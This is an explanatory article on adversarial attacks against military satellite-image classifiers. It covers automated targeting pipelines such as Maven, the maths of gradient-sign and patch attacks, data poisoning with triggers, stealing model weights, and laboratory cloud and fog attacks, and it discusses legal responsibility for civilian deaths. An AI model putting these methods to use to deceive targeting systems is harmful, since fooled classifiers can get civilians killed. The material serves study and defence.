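# Adversarial attacks on military satellite-image classifiers, and whether secret training data protects against them

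## How armed forces sort satellite images by machine, and how such systems can be fooled

A military satellite-image classifier is a machine-learning model that labels what a satellite image shows, such as whether an aircraft is an airliner or a bomber, or whether a building is a warehouse or a barracks. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use these models because satellites deliver far more images than people can look at. Most of the models are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a network by showing it labelled examples and adjusting the weights until it labels most of them correctly.

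Researchers have known since about 2013 that a small, deliberate change to an input can make a neural network get it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) includes an overhead photograph of an airplane that AlexNet, a well-known network, labels "runway" with high confidence after changes too faint to see. An air force that counts an opponent's bombers by machine would want to know whether the opponent could fool its system the same way. A common hope is that keeping the training images secret makes this much harder. Whether it does depends a good deal on how images get from the satellite to the classifier and where along the way an attacker can interfere.

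### From orbit to target list

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a gap in the clouds. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites send out microwave pulses and build images from the echoes, which works at night and through cloud. An attacker can use paint to change an object's colour and brightness in an optical image. Ordinary paint has very little effect on a radar image, because each pixel records the strength of an echo, which depends on the object's shape, material and angle.

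The detail in a satellite image depends on its ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 0.3 metres, typical of high-end commercial satellites, a 4.5-metre car is 15 pixels long and a 35-metre aircraft about 117. At 10 metres, the aircraft is three or four pixels long and the car is smaller than one pixel. Pixel size also limits anyone who wants to lay a pattern on the ground, since a pattern one metre square covers only about 11 pixels at 0.3 metres.

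Software then corrects the raw readings for sensor faults and haze and fits the picture to a map. Neural networks are now used at this stage too, and Xu and colleagues list sharpening, noise removal and cloud removal among their uses. Next, the software cuts the scene into tiles, because detection models typically take inputs of around a thousand pixels square. A scene 15 kilometres square at 0.3 metres per pixel measures 50,000 pixels on a side, which makes 2,500 tiles if they do not overlap. They usually do overlap, because an aircraft that straddles a cut would otherwise appear as two halves, and a later step merges duplicate detections.

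The tiles go to an object detector, a model that locates and labels objects. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A classifier in the strict sense gives a single label to a whole image or a cut-out of one. Military work relies on detectors because nobody knows beforehand where in the scene the aircraft are, but a system can pass the contents of each box to a classifier for a finer label, such as the type of aircraft.

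In late 2026, machines do most of this work in the United States without a person. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery for the US armed forces and intelligence services. Its public web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists detecting, identifying and characterising objects in images and video among the tasks its software does automatically. Private firms also do some of the work. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, relays a company statement about a contract for finding aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars, with automated processing from collection to delivery and results due within hours. The contract is part of Luno, a programme through which NGA buys unclassified commercial analysis. NGA's commercial chief said that 85 to 90 percent of Luno contracts use some form of AI, according to Defense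 Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA's Commercial Chief Says*. So some of the detections that reach the US government come from vendors doing unclassified work, and secrecy about the government's own training data would not necessarily cover their models.

At NGA, computer vision runs first and helps analysts know which images to look at. The analyst then works out what the find means, Rear Adm. Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, said in June 2026. The agency feeds those judgements back into its AI systems as structured data, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in 2025 that the agency puts a standard notice on intelligence produced without human involvement, so that commanders and the president know what they are reading (Breaking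 Defense, *‘No human hands’*). Other jobs remain manual. In July 2026 NGA was still asking industry for software to spot changes worldwide for its base maps, because existing tools need an analyst to mark out each area before any comparison can start, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Seeks AI-Powered Tech for Global GEOINT Change Detection*.

The Pentagon goes from finding targets to striking them largely through Maven, a name for both a project and a software system. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to label drone footage, and NGA took over its imagery work in January 2023. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System as Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and maps for commanders and analysts. The software automatically identifies possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons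 stockpiles, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. The same report describes a March 2026 order to move oversight of Maven from NGA to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The department has since renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office, in a notice that Newsroom America reposted in November.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. In May 2025, Whitworth put the number of active NGA Maven users at 20,000 (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘unchained’*, 2025). In September 2026, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026), though the two men may not have been counting quite the same thing. At the same event, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped US forces strike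 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. These are officials' own figures, and the strike count measures speed and doesn't show how often the image models were right. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in that war for Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) reconstructs a case in which a person made that decision under pressure, after the software had drawn attention to the target. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on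 their way home, and the US military rejected his claim. Because the case comes from a raid in progress, it is a better guide to the last step of the chain than to routine satellite work.

Much less public information is available about other countries. Shabibi mentions Ukrainian drones and Israel's algorithmic decision-support systems as the usual examples in a run of articles about AI warfare in 2026. This is decent evidence that both countries use AI in war, but it does not show which steps, from capturing a satellite image to labelling it, either has automated. Terrill includes allies among the users of Maven, so some other forces probably work from the same American detections. Several large militaries probably run similar systems, but the detailed evidence is American, and most of it comes from officials and contractors with a reason to advertise.

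### Two kinds of error, and one score

A detector can miss a real target (a false negative) or report one that isn't there (a false positive). Suppose ten aircraft stand on the airfield and the detector returns twelve boxes, eight of them on aircraft. It has made two false negatives and four false positives. Its recall, the share of real aircraft it found, is 0.8. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are right, is 0.67. An operator can trade recall against precision by moving the confidence threshold. A lower threshold finds more aircraft but also produces more false positives.

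Researchers summarize all this in one number, mean average precision (mAP). They count a box as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the true outline enough. Commonly, the shared area must be at least half of the total area the two cover. They then lower the confidence threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve as the average precision for that object class. The mAP is the mean across all classes and ranges from 0 to 1.

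mAP is a crude measure of an attack's effect. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 could mean that the detector missed half the aircraft or that it reported many that weren't there, and the difference would matter greatly to a commander. Averaging over classes can also hide the damage. If a detector scores 0.8 on each of fifteen classes and an attack reduces its score on bombers alone to zero, the mAP drops only to about 0.75. Studies of classifiers mostly use the attack success rate instead, which is the share of adversarial examples that produce a wrong label.

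Human review is a real safeguard against false positives, or invented targets, but a weak one against false negatives, or hidden targets. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research institute RAND by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes a near-future arrangement in which people can check only a small percentage of the incoming feeds and therefore review what the machines flag. An analyst can then throw out a false positive, though this takes time, but won't see a false negative unless another sensor picks up the same object. The same is probably true at NGA, since Baker describes a similar working order there.

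### Why small changes can flip a label

A model receives an image as a list of numbers, x, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). During training, a program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, L, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. An attacker who has the trained model can use the same calculations to increase L by changing the image instead of the weights.

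The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇L, has one entry per pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, uses only the sign of each entry:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x' is the altered image. The method brightens a pixel by ε if that would raise the loss and darkens it by ε if darkening would. No pixel changes by more than ε, so the picture looks the same when ε is small. The method can ignore the size of the gradient because the only limit is ε per pixel. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. Under this limit, the sum is largest when every pixel changes by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, even pixels that have little effect on it.

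Small changes to many pixels can add up to flip a classifier's label. Consider a simple classifier that takes a 100-by-100-pixel cut-out, multiplies each of the 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the image "aircraft" if the total is above zero. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker shifts each pixel by 0.01, about two and a half levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0. An image that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4 and is no longer labelled "aircraft".

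Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundred times less than when an attacker coordinates them. Good results on grainy or hazy images are therefore poor evidence that a classifier can withstand an attack. In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) ranked object detectors for overhead images under natural disturbances and adversarial attacks. Two versions of the YOLO detector took first place under all seven natural disturbances, which ranged from sensor noise to snow, but neither came first under any of the four attacks.

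Real networks are not linear, so the sum above is only an approximation, and it gets worse as the image moves further from where it started. Attackers therefore take many small steps and recalculate the gradient at each one. The standard version, projected gradient descent, trims the result after every step to keep it within the ε limit and within valid pixel values. With a single step of size ε, it reduces to the gradient-sign formula. Linearity probably doesn't fully explain adversarial examples, but it does explain how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a wrong answer. The method also works on detectors, with a different loss. For instance, the loss can be built from the confidence scores of the boxes, so that lowering those scores makes boxes drop out of the list.

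### What an attacker touches, and what an attacker knows

The toy case was a digital attack, which changes the image after capture. To carry one out, an opponent needs access to the computers between the satellite and the model. A physical attack changes the object or the scene before the satellite passes over. Mei and colleagues point out that digital perturbations tend to fail in the physical world because they are faint and cover the whole image, and a camera does not pick them up.

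Physical attackers usually accept that their changes will be visible. Their standard tool is the adversarial patch, a bounded pattern computed to cause errors wherever it appears in a scene. In the toy classifier, an attacker who controls only 100 of the 10,000 pixels must shift each by 1.0, from full black to full white or the reverse, to move the score by 1.0. Anyone looking at the image would notice such a pattern. The patch must also work despite haze, shadow, changes in viewing angle and the coarse pixels of a satellite camera, problems that someone editing an image file doesn't face. Zhang and colleagues assumed physical attacks throughout their military scenario, partly because an opponent already inside the network could do more harm in other ways than by altering pixels.

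The gradient-sign formula also requires the gradient, which an attacker can compute exactly only with a copy of the target model. An attack made with full knowledge of the target model, including its weights, is called a white-box attack, and one made without access to the weights is called a black-box attack. Black-box attackers usually design the adversarial example on a surrogate model, which they train or download, and hope that it also works on the target. This transfer does happen, but to widely varying degrees. An attacker with query access, meaning the ability to submit images to the target and see its outputs, can instead use those outputs to estimate the gradient.

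Papers define these terms differently. Xu and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who can see the target's outputs, while Zhang and colleagues use it for one who knows nothing about the target. Mei and colleagues use a middle category, "grey-box", for partial knowledge. Two papers can therefore both report success against a "black box" even though one attacker could submit thousands of test images to the model and the other had never seen it respond.

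Training data fits the white-box/black-box division especially badly. Xu and colleagues count it among the things a white-box attacker has, but someone could obtain the images without the weights, or the weights without the images. An attacker with only the weights can compute the gradient for any picture, even if the training set is secret. An attacker with only the images is still making a black-box attack by the definition above, but can train a surrogate on the same images as the target. Keeping those images secret can make the surrogate worse. At least some military training sets are classified. Mazol complained, in Harper's report, that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on a classified data set.

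All of these attacks leave the model unchanged. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, in some cases only when a chosen trigger appears in the image. This requires a way to get material into the training set, which is different from being able to read it. NGA feeds analysts' findings back into its AI systems, so its data keep growing after a model enters service, and poisoned material could get in for as long as the agency keeps retraining.

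## What an opponent could gain: the threat analyses

An army gains from a wrong label only if the label keeps its missile launcher off a target list or sends the other side's analysts and bombs to the wrong place. Writers on the subject describe roughly four goals: hiding something, flooding the opponent with false reports, passing off a military object as civilian, and passing off a civilian object as military. These differ a lot in difficulty and in who gets hurt. The RAND study by Zhang and colleagues, which unlike most threat analyses includes its own experiments, covers only hiding.

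### Four goals

In RAND's scenario, US forces are looking for one valuable object that an opponent wants to keep hidden. They have optical images, radar images and intercepted signals. A neural network searches each feed, another program combines the results, and people review only the positives. If the software misses the object, the opponent can still use it. The scenario assumes that at least one sensor picks up the object in some form, so finding it depends on whether the software recognizes it in the data. Using several kinds of sensor makes the object harder to hide, because a printed pattern that confuses the optical model has no effect on a radar echo or a radio intercept.

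An opponent also has to keep a target hidden over repeated satellite passes. As an invented example, suppose a pattern defeats the detector on 90 percent of passes and each pass is independent. The chance that the target stays hidden through ten passes is then 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. In practice, the failures would probably cluster, since a pattern that works under one sun angle should work again the next clear morning, so the true figure could be higher. Either way, hiding a launcher for one afternoon is much easier than hiding a factory for a year.

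Flooding uses up analysts' time. Suppose a search covers 1,000,000 tiles, 100 of which contain one real target each. These numbers are also invented, but at 2,500 tiles per scene they correspond to 400 scenes, or an area about the size of Portugal. If the detector finds 90 percent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the empty tiles, it produces 90 true reports and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one report in a hundred is right, and an analyst who spent a minute on each would need 168 hours to get through them.

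In this example, the false reports far outnumber the true ones even without an attack, because real targets are so rare. If the opponent puts out 1,000 decoys and the detector reports 90 percent of them, the analysts get 900 more reports, which is only about 9 percent more work. Decoys reduce the usefulness of a good detector far more. If the false alarm rate were one in 100,000, the analysts would receive about 10 false reports alongside the 90 true ones and could nearly trust the list. Just 100 decoys would add 90 false reports and cut the precision from 90 percent to 47 percent.

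The defenders can raise the confidence threshold to reduce the number of reports, but this may also help the opponent. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the original false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and the share of targets found from 90 percent to 60 percent. About 1,000 false reports remain, and the detector misses 40 real targets instead of 10, so the false reports have in effect hidden 30 targets. Zhang and colleagues expect that enough false reports would eventually lead US forces to ignore the system. They also point out that the defenders can immediately use images of the decoys for retraining. They left deception for later work, partly because their sponsor preferred a study of hiding.

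A decoy's value depends heavily on whether it has to fool people as well as software. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) recalls the inflatable tanks that the Allies set up across the Channel from Calais before D-Day. German reconnaissance mistook them for an invasion force. Those tanks had to look real to a human eye, whereas Comiter argues that a few stray marks can be enough to fool a machine. That's true, but where an analyst checks the software's reports, a mark that fools only the machine wastes a moment of the analyst's time, while an inflatable tank that fools both may lead the military to waste a missile on it.

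The third goal is to make a military object pass as civilian. The detector still lists the object but mislabels it, for example calling a missile launcher a lorry. An analyst who opens the image may well correct the label, but one who has asked the software only for launchers will never open it. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, describes a related trick in which the opponent leaves its own compound undisguised and makes the system report dozens of civilians on the roof. A weapon programmed to hold fire when too many civilians are nearby would then cancel the strike.

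Making a civilian object pass as military is the goal with the worst consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022) describe a hypothetical attack that would do this and also hide real tanks. In peacetime, an opponent paints red stars on armoured vehicles that it thinks the other side is photographing. The other side trains a model on the photographs, and the model comes to associate the star with armour. When war starts, the opponent leaves the star off its tanks so that the model misses them, and paints it on civilian vehicles so that the model reports them as combatants. For this to work, the star would have to be in most of the training images and large enough to show up. A star on a vehicle would cover only a few pixels of a satellite image, so the attack suits drone footage better.

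Kwik gives two reasons why an armed force might want civilian false positives. It may only want the opponent to waste ammunition and not care what gets hit. Or it may want the civilian deaths, because they would turn local people and foreign opinion against the opponent, which might then have to withdraw a system that otherwise worked. A weaker side could do this to a much richer one using a printer. The digital-rights group EFF warned the defence community early on, in a white paper written soon after Google announced that it would leave Project Maven, that markings could make a harmless object look like a threat, or the reverse.

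Some of these goals are harder to achieve than others. Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish attacks that need a specific error from attacks that can use any error. Kwik uses this distinction to argue that the more specific the goal, the less an opponent can rely on achieving it. The easiest goal is to lower a system's accuracy until its owners stop trusting it. Any wrong answer will hide a launcher, but getting an apartment block labeled as a barracks requires one particular answer, and an opponent outside the system usually cannot check which answer the classifier gave.

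### Where an opponent could get in

An opponent controls the scene, at least on its own territory, and can paint roofs, park decoys and hang netting without breaking into any computer system. It can also buy a commercial satellite image of the result and run its own detector on the image, though this won't show how the target model would respond. Anything between the ground and the model, from haze to image correction, can spoil an adversarial pattern.

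Interfering with the sensor takes more equipment, but an opponent that can do it has little need for adversarial patterns. Zhang and colleagues note that radar transmitters on the ground could add noise or false objects anywhere in a radar image, provided the operator can track the satellite accurately. Because this could fool both people and software, the researchers see no reason for an opponent with such equipment to limit itself to noise that fools only a neural network. The same reasoning applies to a laser that dazzles an optical camera.

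The transmission link looks like a poor place to alter pixels. An opponent would have to intercept the signal, get past any encryption, change the data and pass it on in a form that the ground station accepts. Jamming the signal is much simpler. An altered image would still have to go through correction, map-fitting and tiling, and each step can blur a faint pattern that depends on exact pixel values. Zhang and colleagues exclude digital changes at the sensor or between it and the model from their study, so anyone judging the risk there has to reason mostly from how images are transmitted and processed.

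The same applies to the commercial supplier, which is a more worrying case. NGA buys detections as well as images from private firms, so an intruder at one of those firms might reach image files after most of the processing, just before the model reads them. Comiter calls commercial firms unable or unwilling to address cybersecurity, but this is a general complaint from 2019, not evidence about satellite companies in particular. Comiter's point about shared systems may matter more here. A specialist firm can afford better protection than each of its customers could, but a successful attack on a model that many customers share affects all of them.

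The agency's own network is the last point of entry. Zhang and colleagues set it aside because an intruder there could do more harm in other ways than by altering pixels, but they didn't test this argument or compare the costs.

An intruder who wants to do as much damage as possible in a short time would do better to wipe an image archive than to relabel a few aircraft. But the agency would notice and start to restore its files, whereas a detector that misses one type of launcher could go on missing it for months. For this reason, Comiter expects attackers to be very sparing and to save an attack for a moment of extreme importance, so that the defenders see no sign of trouble until then. EFF similarly warned that people who are distant from a system or have little input may take longer to realize that an enemy has compromised it. Some of RAND's findings also support the case for stealth.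 Zhang and colleagues say that an opponent can use an adversarial attack only once if the defenders discover it, and that attacks which cause false negatives are hard to discover.

An intruder could stay hidden without altering pixels, however. Anyone who can reach a model's inputs can probably reach its outputs too, and deleting a line from a list of detections takes no knowledge of neural networks. The intruder could also copy the model's weights. The opponent could then use them to design a white-box attack and carry it out long after the break-in, by painting objects in the scene. Comiter notes that ordinary cyberattacks can supply the datasets and model details that attackers need to design adversarial inputs. So RAND's argument is decent evidence that a network intruder wouldn't bother altering pixels, but not that the image models are safe from such an intruder.

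The argument is weaker still for suppliers, because an intruder at a satellite company is not inside the agency's network and may have no way to reach it. Wiping the company's servers would only make the agency switch to a competitor. Tampering with the images could be the most useful thing such an intruder can do. Even then, a crude edit might work better than adversarial noise. Pasting an empty patch of tarmac over a bomber would fool the analyst as well as the detector. But faint noise leaves the bomber visible, so the tampering would go unnoticed if someone compared the picture by eye with another company's image.

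An opponent can also learn about a model without a break-in. Comiter worries about captured drones that carry models on board, as do Starck and colleagues. A model for satellite images can run in a data centre, where nobody will capture it on a battlefield, but Comiter expects armed forces to reuse models and tools widely, so a captured drone might still carry a closely related model. Starck and colleagues also suggest that an opponent could send out different types of vehicle and watch which ones provoke a response. This seems much less promising against satellite analysis, which usually leads to no visible response. When there is one, such as an air strike, a person may have chosen it for reasons that had little to do with the model.

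### Would ordinary camouflage do the job?

Comiter and RAND disagree about how much this threat matters. Comiter describes it as severe and already present. Unlike ordinary software flaws, which are mistakes that programmers can fix, this weakness comes from the way neural networks learn, and in 2019 Comiter knew of no leading method that was free of it. In battle, such attacks would be difficult or impossible to detect. Comiter suggests watching for break-ins where training data is stored and investigating any surprising drop in a system's performance. The second method won't help much with hidden targets, because nobody can measure a drop in performance without knowing what the system missed.

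Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They compare the problem to radar and radio in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's devices and the faster side had the advantage. They estimate that noticing an attack can take almost any length of time, since it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. Developing a countermeasure would then take days to weeks, updating the software hours, and retraining the staff weeks. This is compatible with Comiter's claim that the weakness is permanent. Defenders can retrain a model against a pattern they have found, but the attacker can then compute another.

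Comiter and RAND also mean different things by "practical". Comiter argues that attacks are practical by comparing them with deepfakes, which began as advanced research and soon became something amateurs could make with an app. Comiter thinks an attack tool could be packaged the same way in a weekend. That may be right about computing the pattern, but RAND's doubts are mostly about printing it, putting it in place and getting it to work from far away. In RAND's drone trial, printed patches stopped working above about 100 feet, and an app that computes the pattern doesn't solve that problem.

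Zhang and colleagues also ask whether the opponent has an easier option. They draw on Gilmer and colleagues' conclusion that many of the threat models in the research literature are unrealistic or contrived. The same objection could be made to the opening example in Comiter's paper, in which a terrorist puts tape on a stop sign so that self-driving cars read it as a green light. The terrorist could take the sign down instead. For military systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend asking whether the opponent wants to interfere with the mission, what it could plausibly do, what that would cost, and how cheaply the defenders could respond.

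RAND's only measured comparison between adversarial and ordinary methods used sound, not images. The researchers tested a model that identified the right speaker in recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers 82 percent of the time on average. Adversarial noise reduced this to 70 percent, plain static to 56 percent, and lowering the sampling rate, which discards some of the sound, to 32 percent. The comparison is a bit unfair to the adversarial method, which was designed to fool software that transcribes speech and did so every time in RAND's tests. The ordinary methods also left obvious traces. When the researchers plotted the clips by their statistical properties, the clips altered by ordinary methods formed separate clusters, while the adversarial clips were much harder to tell from clean ones.

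The trade-off in images is probably similar. A tarpaulin hides a tank's outline from every optical model, and the opponent doesn't need to know anything about the models. But an analyst who sees the tarpaulin can tell that something is under it. RAND did not compare nets or tarpaulins with adversarial patches, so for satellite images the claim that ordinary camouflage is cheaper and better is still only an argument, though a fairly strong one.

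The two methods aren't sharply distinct either. Starck and colleagues imagine a targeting system trained on tanks in desert camouflage. An opponent who knows this can repaint its tanks in woodland colours, and the system may no longer recognize them. Repainting needs only ordinary paint and no calculation, but it exploits a gap in what the model learned and depends on knowing something about the training data.

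RAND's scepticism is most convincing for the case it examined, hiding a vehicle from overhead cameras. The study left out decoys and civilian objects that pass as military, so it provides little evidence about them. Its conclusions may also become outdated quickly. While the study was under way, other researchers published an attack on speaker recognition that worked through the air, without access to the model's internals, in 70 to 100 percent of tests. Those tests took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone, and Zhang and colleagues still doubted the attack's military value, but they concluded that attacks on audio systems could be approaching operational relevance.

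### Who is responsible when a fooled system kills civilians

Suppose one side uses a weapon that picks its own targets with a neural network. The other side hangs patterned banners over some apartment buildings, and the network labels the buildings as military. The weapon fires on them and kills residents. Kwik suggests a case much like this and asks which side carried out the attack.

The answer matters because the law of armed conflict places its strictest duties on the attacker. An attacker must aim only at military targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and must take precautions to reduce that harm. Many of these duties come from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Normally the attacker is whoever fires, and the other side may use decoys and other ruses. If a decoy makes a bomb miss, the force that dropped the bomb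 is still the attacker. By this reasoning, the people who hung the banners would not have had to weigh the residents' lives against the military benefit. They would still have had some much weaker duties, such as taking constant care to spare civilians.

Kwik argues that responsibility should shift to the side using a countermeasure when it could reasonably foresee the harm. An attack in the legal sense involves violence, but many states and legal experts accept that a cyber operation, though not violent in itself, is an attack if death, injury or damage is a foreseeable result. Kwik applies the same test to adversarial patterns. The side that hung the banners may have wanted only to draw fire away from its own troops. But it could foresee that a weapon drawn to an apartment building would kill the residents, so hanging the banners was an attack, and it had an attacker's duties. If it chose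 the buildings because people lived in them, it attacked civilians on purpose, which may be a war crime.

Kwik's position goes further than the *Oslo Manual* of 2020, a non-binding statement of the law by a group of experts. As Kwik describes it, the manual transfers an attacker's duties to someone who interferes with a weapon to make it hit a chosen target or civilians, or strike indiscriminately. If the person merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the duties stay with its user. Kwik goes further because the user often can't see the pattern or recognize what it does, so leaving the duties with the user would often leave the residents unprotected in practice.

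Under this proposal, the user must still keep checking that its systems are reliable and step in when civilians are in danger, even if the other side has broken the law. But Kwik limits these duties to countermeasures the user could foresee and identify. An army that kept using the weapon after it had hit two apartment buildings would have a hard time claiming it couldn't have known.

Foreseeability also depends on time and on other people's choices. Kwik considers an opponent who poisons a system that its user will deploy a month later, at a time and place the user chooses. That harm is too remote for the poisoning to count as an attack, although a backdoor that the opponent can trigger at will is a much clearer case. By the same logic, responsibility would probably shift less readily for satellite images than for the weapon in the example, because Kwik assumes systems that can do the damage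 themselves. If an analyst has to look at the picture and a commander has to approve the strike, the side with the banners can say that it expected one of them to recognize an apartment block. That excuse is weaker if the analysts don't look carefully, and the opponent may know that they are short of time.

Kwik doesn't normally count hiding as an attack, because it makes violence less likely, though some lawyers might disagree if it seriously damaged the other side's military capacity. But pretending to have protected status, for instance as a civilian or a Red Cross worker, to betray an enemy's trust is perfidy, which the law restricts. A pattern that makes a classifier label soldiers as "civilian" looks quite similar. Kwik tentatively thinks that perfidy means deceiving a human, and that a machine following its program can't be deceived in that sense. The case for calling it perfidy is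 stronger if an operator reads the false label and calls off a strike because of it.

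## Laboratory attacks on optical satellite images

RAND and Comiter disagree about whether an opponent would bother with adversarial examples at all. Laboratory experiments measure only how often a model misclassifies a satellite image after someone has changed the file. If the attacker has the model's weights, the model is nearly always wrong. Mei and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, on classifiers for aerial scenes, and even the most robust classifier's accuracy fell below 0.05 percent. The more informative experiments make the attack harder by requiring one pattern to work on several images, withholding the weights, or requiring the change to look natural.

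### One place on several dates

Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) believed that *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* was the first study of adversarial examples in visible-light satellite images. Their attacks were digital but designed to resemble physical ones. They took into account that a pattern on the ground has to fool the classifier in every picture, even as crops, shadows and haze change between satellite passes.

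They used Functional Map of the World, a public collection of over a million satellite images from 200 countries, labelled with 63 uses of land and buildings. From it they took 66 places with at least eight usable pictures each. The target was a classifier that the collection's creators had published, and the attack was white-box. In the centre of each picture, the researchers pasted an opaque square made of half-metre tiles of solid colour. The square was 30, 40 or 50 metres wide, and they used each picture's ground sample distance to scale it correctly. A program then chose the colours by solving, in simplified form:

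minimize over r: Σᵢ L(xᵢ ⊕ tᵢ(r), ℓ)

Here r is the pattern, xᵢ is the i-th picture of the place, tᵢ scales the pattern to fit that picture, and ⊕ pastes it in. L is the loss measured against ℓ, the wrong label that the attacker wants. This method lowers that loss, unlike the gradient-sign method, which raises the loss for the right label. Because the program sums the loss over all the pictures, a colour that helps in one season and hurts in another gains the attacker little. Two other terms, omitted here, discouraged patterns that stood out from the ground beneath them or did not follow strong edges such as rooflines.

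When the program had only the first picture of each place, the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted 12 to 19 percent of the time, depending on the size of the square. With the first four pictures, the rate rose to between 31 and 53 percent. Someone hiding an object needs only a wrong label, and the classifier gave one for up to 51 percent of pictures in the first case and up to 67 percent in the second.

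These rates probably overstate how well the attack works. Czaja and colleagues measured success across each whole sequence, apparently including the pictures used to design the pattern. In a sequence of eight, one design picture makes up 12.5 percent and four make up 50 percent. A pattern that worked only on its design pictures could therefore score almost as well as most of these did, so it's hard to tell how well a pattern would work on a later satellite pass. Some of the errors may also have come simply from covering the middle of the picture, and the researchers didn't test a plain square of the same size to check.

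The effect was fragile. In one example, a square pattern pasted onto a helipad made the classifier label one picture "office building", but the classifier correctly labelled a second, very similar picture with the same pattern. The pictures did not line up exactly, so the pattern landed in a slightly different place in each. Attacks also tended to fail on large sites such as stadiums and shopping malls. The software shrinks every site to the same number of pixels, so a 50-metre square takes up fewer of them on a bigger site.

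The other conditions favoured the attacker. Czaja and colleagues kept only correctly classified images with little cloud, a high sun and the satellite not far from overhead. They treated the ground as flat and ignored how colours blend at the edge of the square.

### Changes disguised as cloud and fog

Anyone looking at the picture would probably notice a 50-metre square of coloured tiles. In *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) instead disguised the change as cloud, which they drew with a computer graphics method called Perlin noise. The program lays a grid over the picture and gives each grid point an arrow. A pixel's brightness depends on how well the arrows at the four surrounding grid points line up with the direction to that pixel, with nearer points counting for more. This produces smooth blotches, and adding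 together those from coarse and fine grids creates something that looks a lot like cloud. The program then blends the cloud into the picture, replacing up to 65 percent of a pixel's original value.

The attacker in this study can't see the classifier's weights but can submit pictures and get back a probability for every label. To design a cloud, the attacker only has to search for 58 numbers. A small neural network turns 52 of them into a full set of arrows, and the other six set the mix of grids and the thickness. The search starts with 100 random clouds, combines their numbers to make new ones, and keeps a new cloud if it lowers the probability of the right label without changing the picture too much. It stops when the label changes or after 3,000 queries.

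Ma and colleagues tested eight classifiers on each of two public datasets. UC Merced has 2,100 overhead pictures of US urban areas in 21 classes, and NWPU-RESISC45 has 31,500 pictures in 45 classes, though the researchers removed the class "cloud". The attack changed the label of 91 percent of the UC Merced pictures and 95 percent of the NWPU pictures, with averages of about 207 and 149 queries per success. Since each generation had 100 clouds, many labels must have changed in the first generation or two, before breeding could improve the clouds much. Much of the success probably comes from trying a hundred random clouds and using any that works. Ma and colleagues don't report how often a single random cloud would have been enough.

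*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did report such a baseline for fog. Its attack, FogFool, also starts from Perlin noise, but it is white-box. The fog layer supplies 60 percent of every pixel's value and the original picture supplies the rest. With random fog of this density, most of the eight classifiers tested kept over 90 percent of their normal accuracy. After the program adjusted the fog in 20 gradient-sign steps, with a light blur after each, the attack changed the label of 97 percent of UC Merced pictures and nearly 100 percent of NWPU pictures. It did about as well when it had to produce a specific wrong label.

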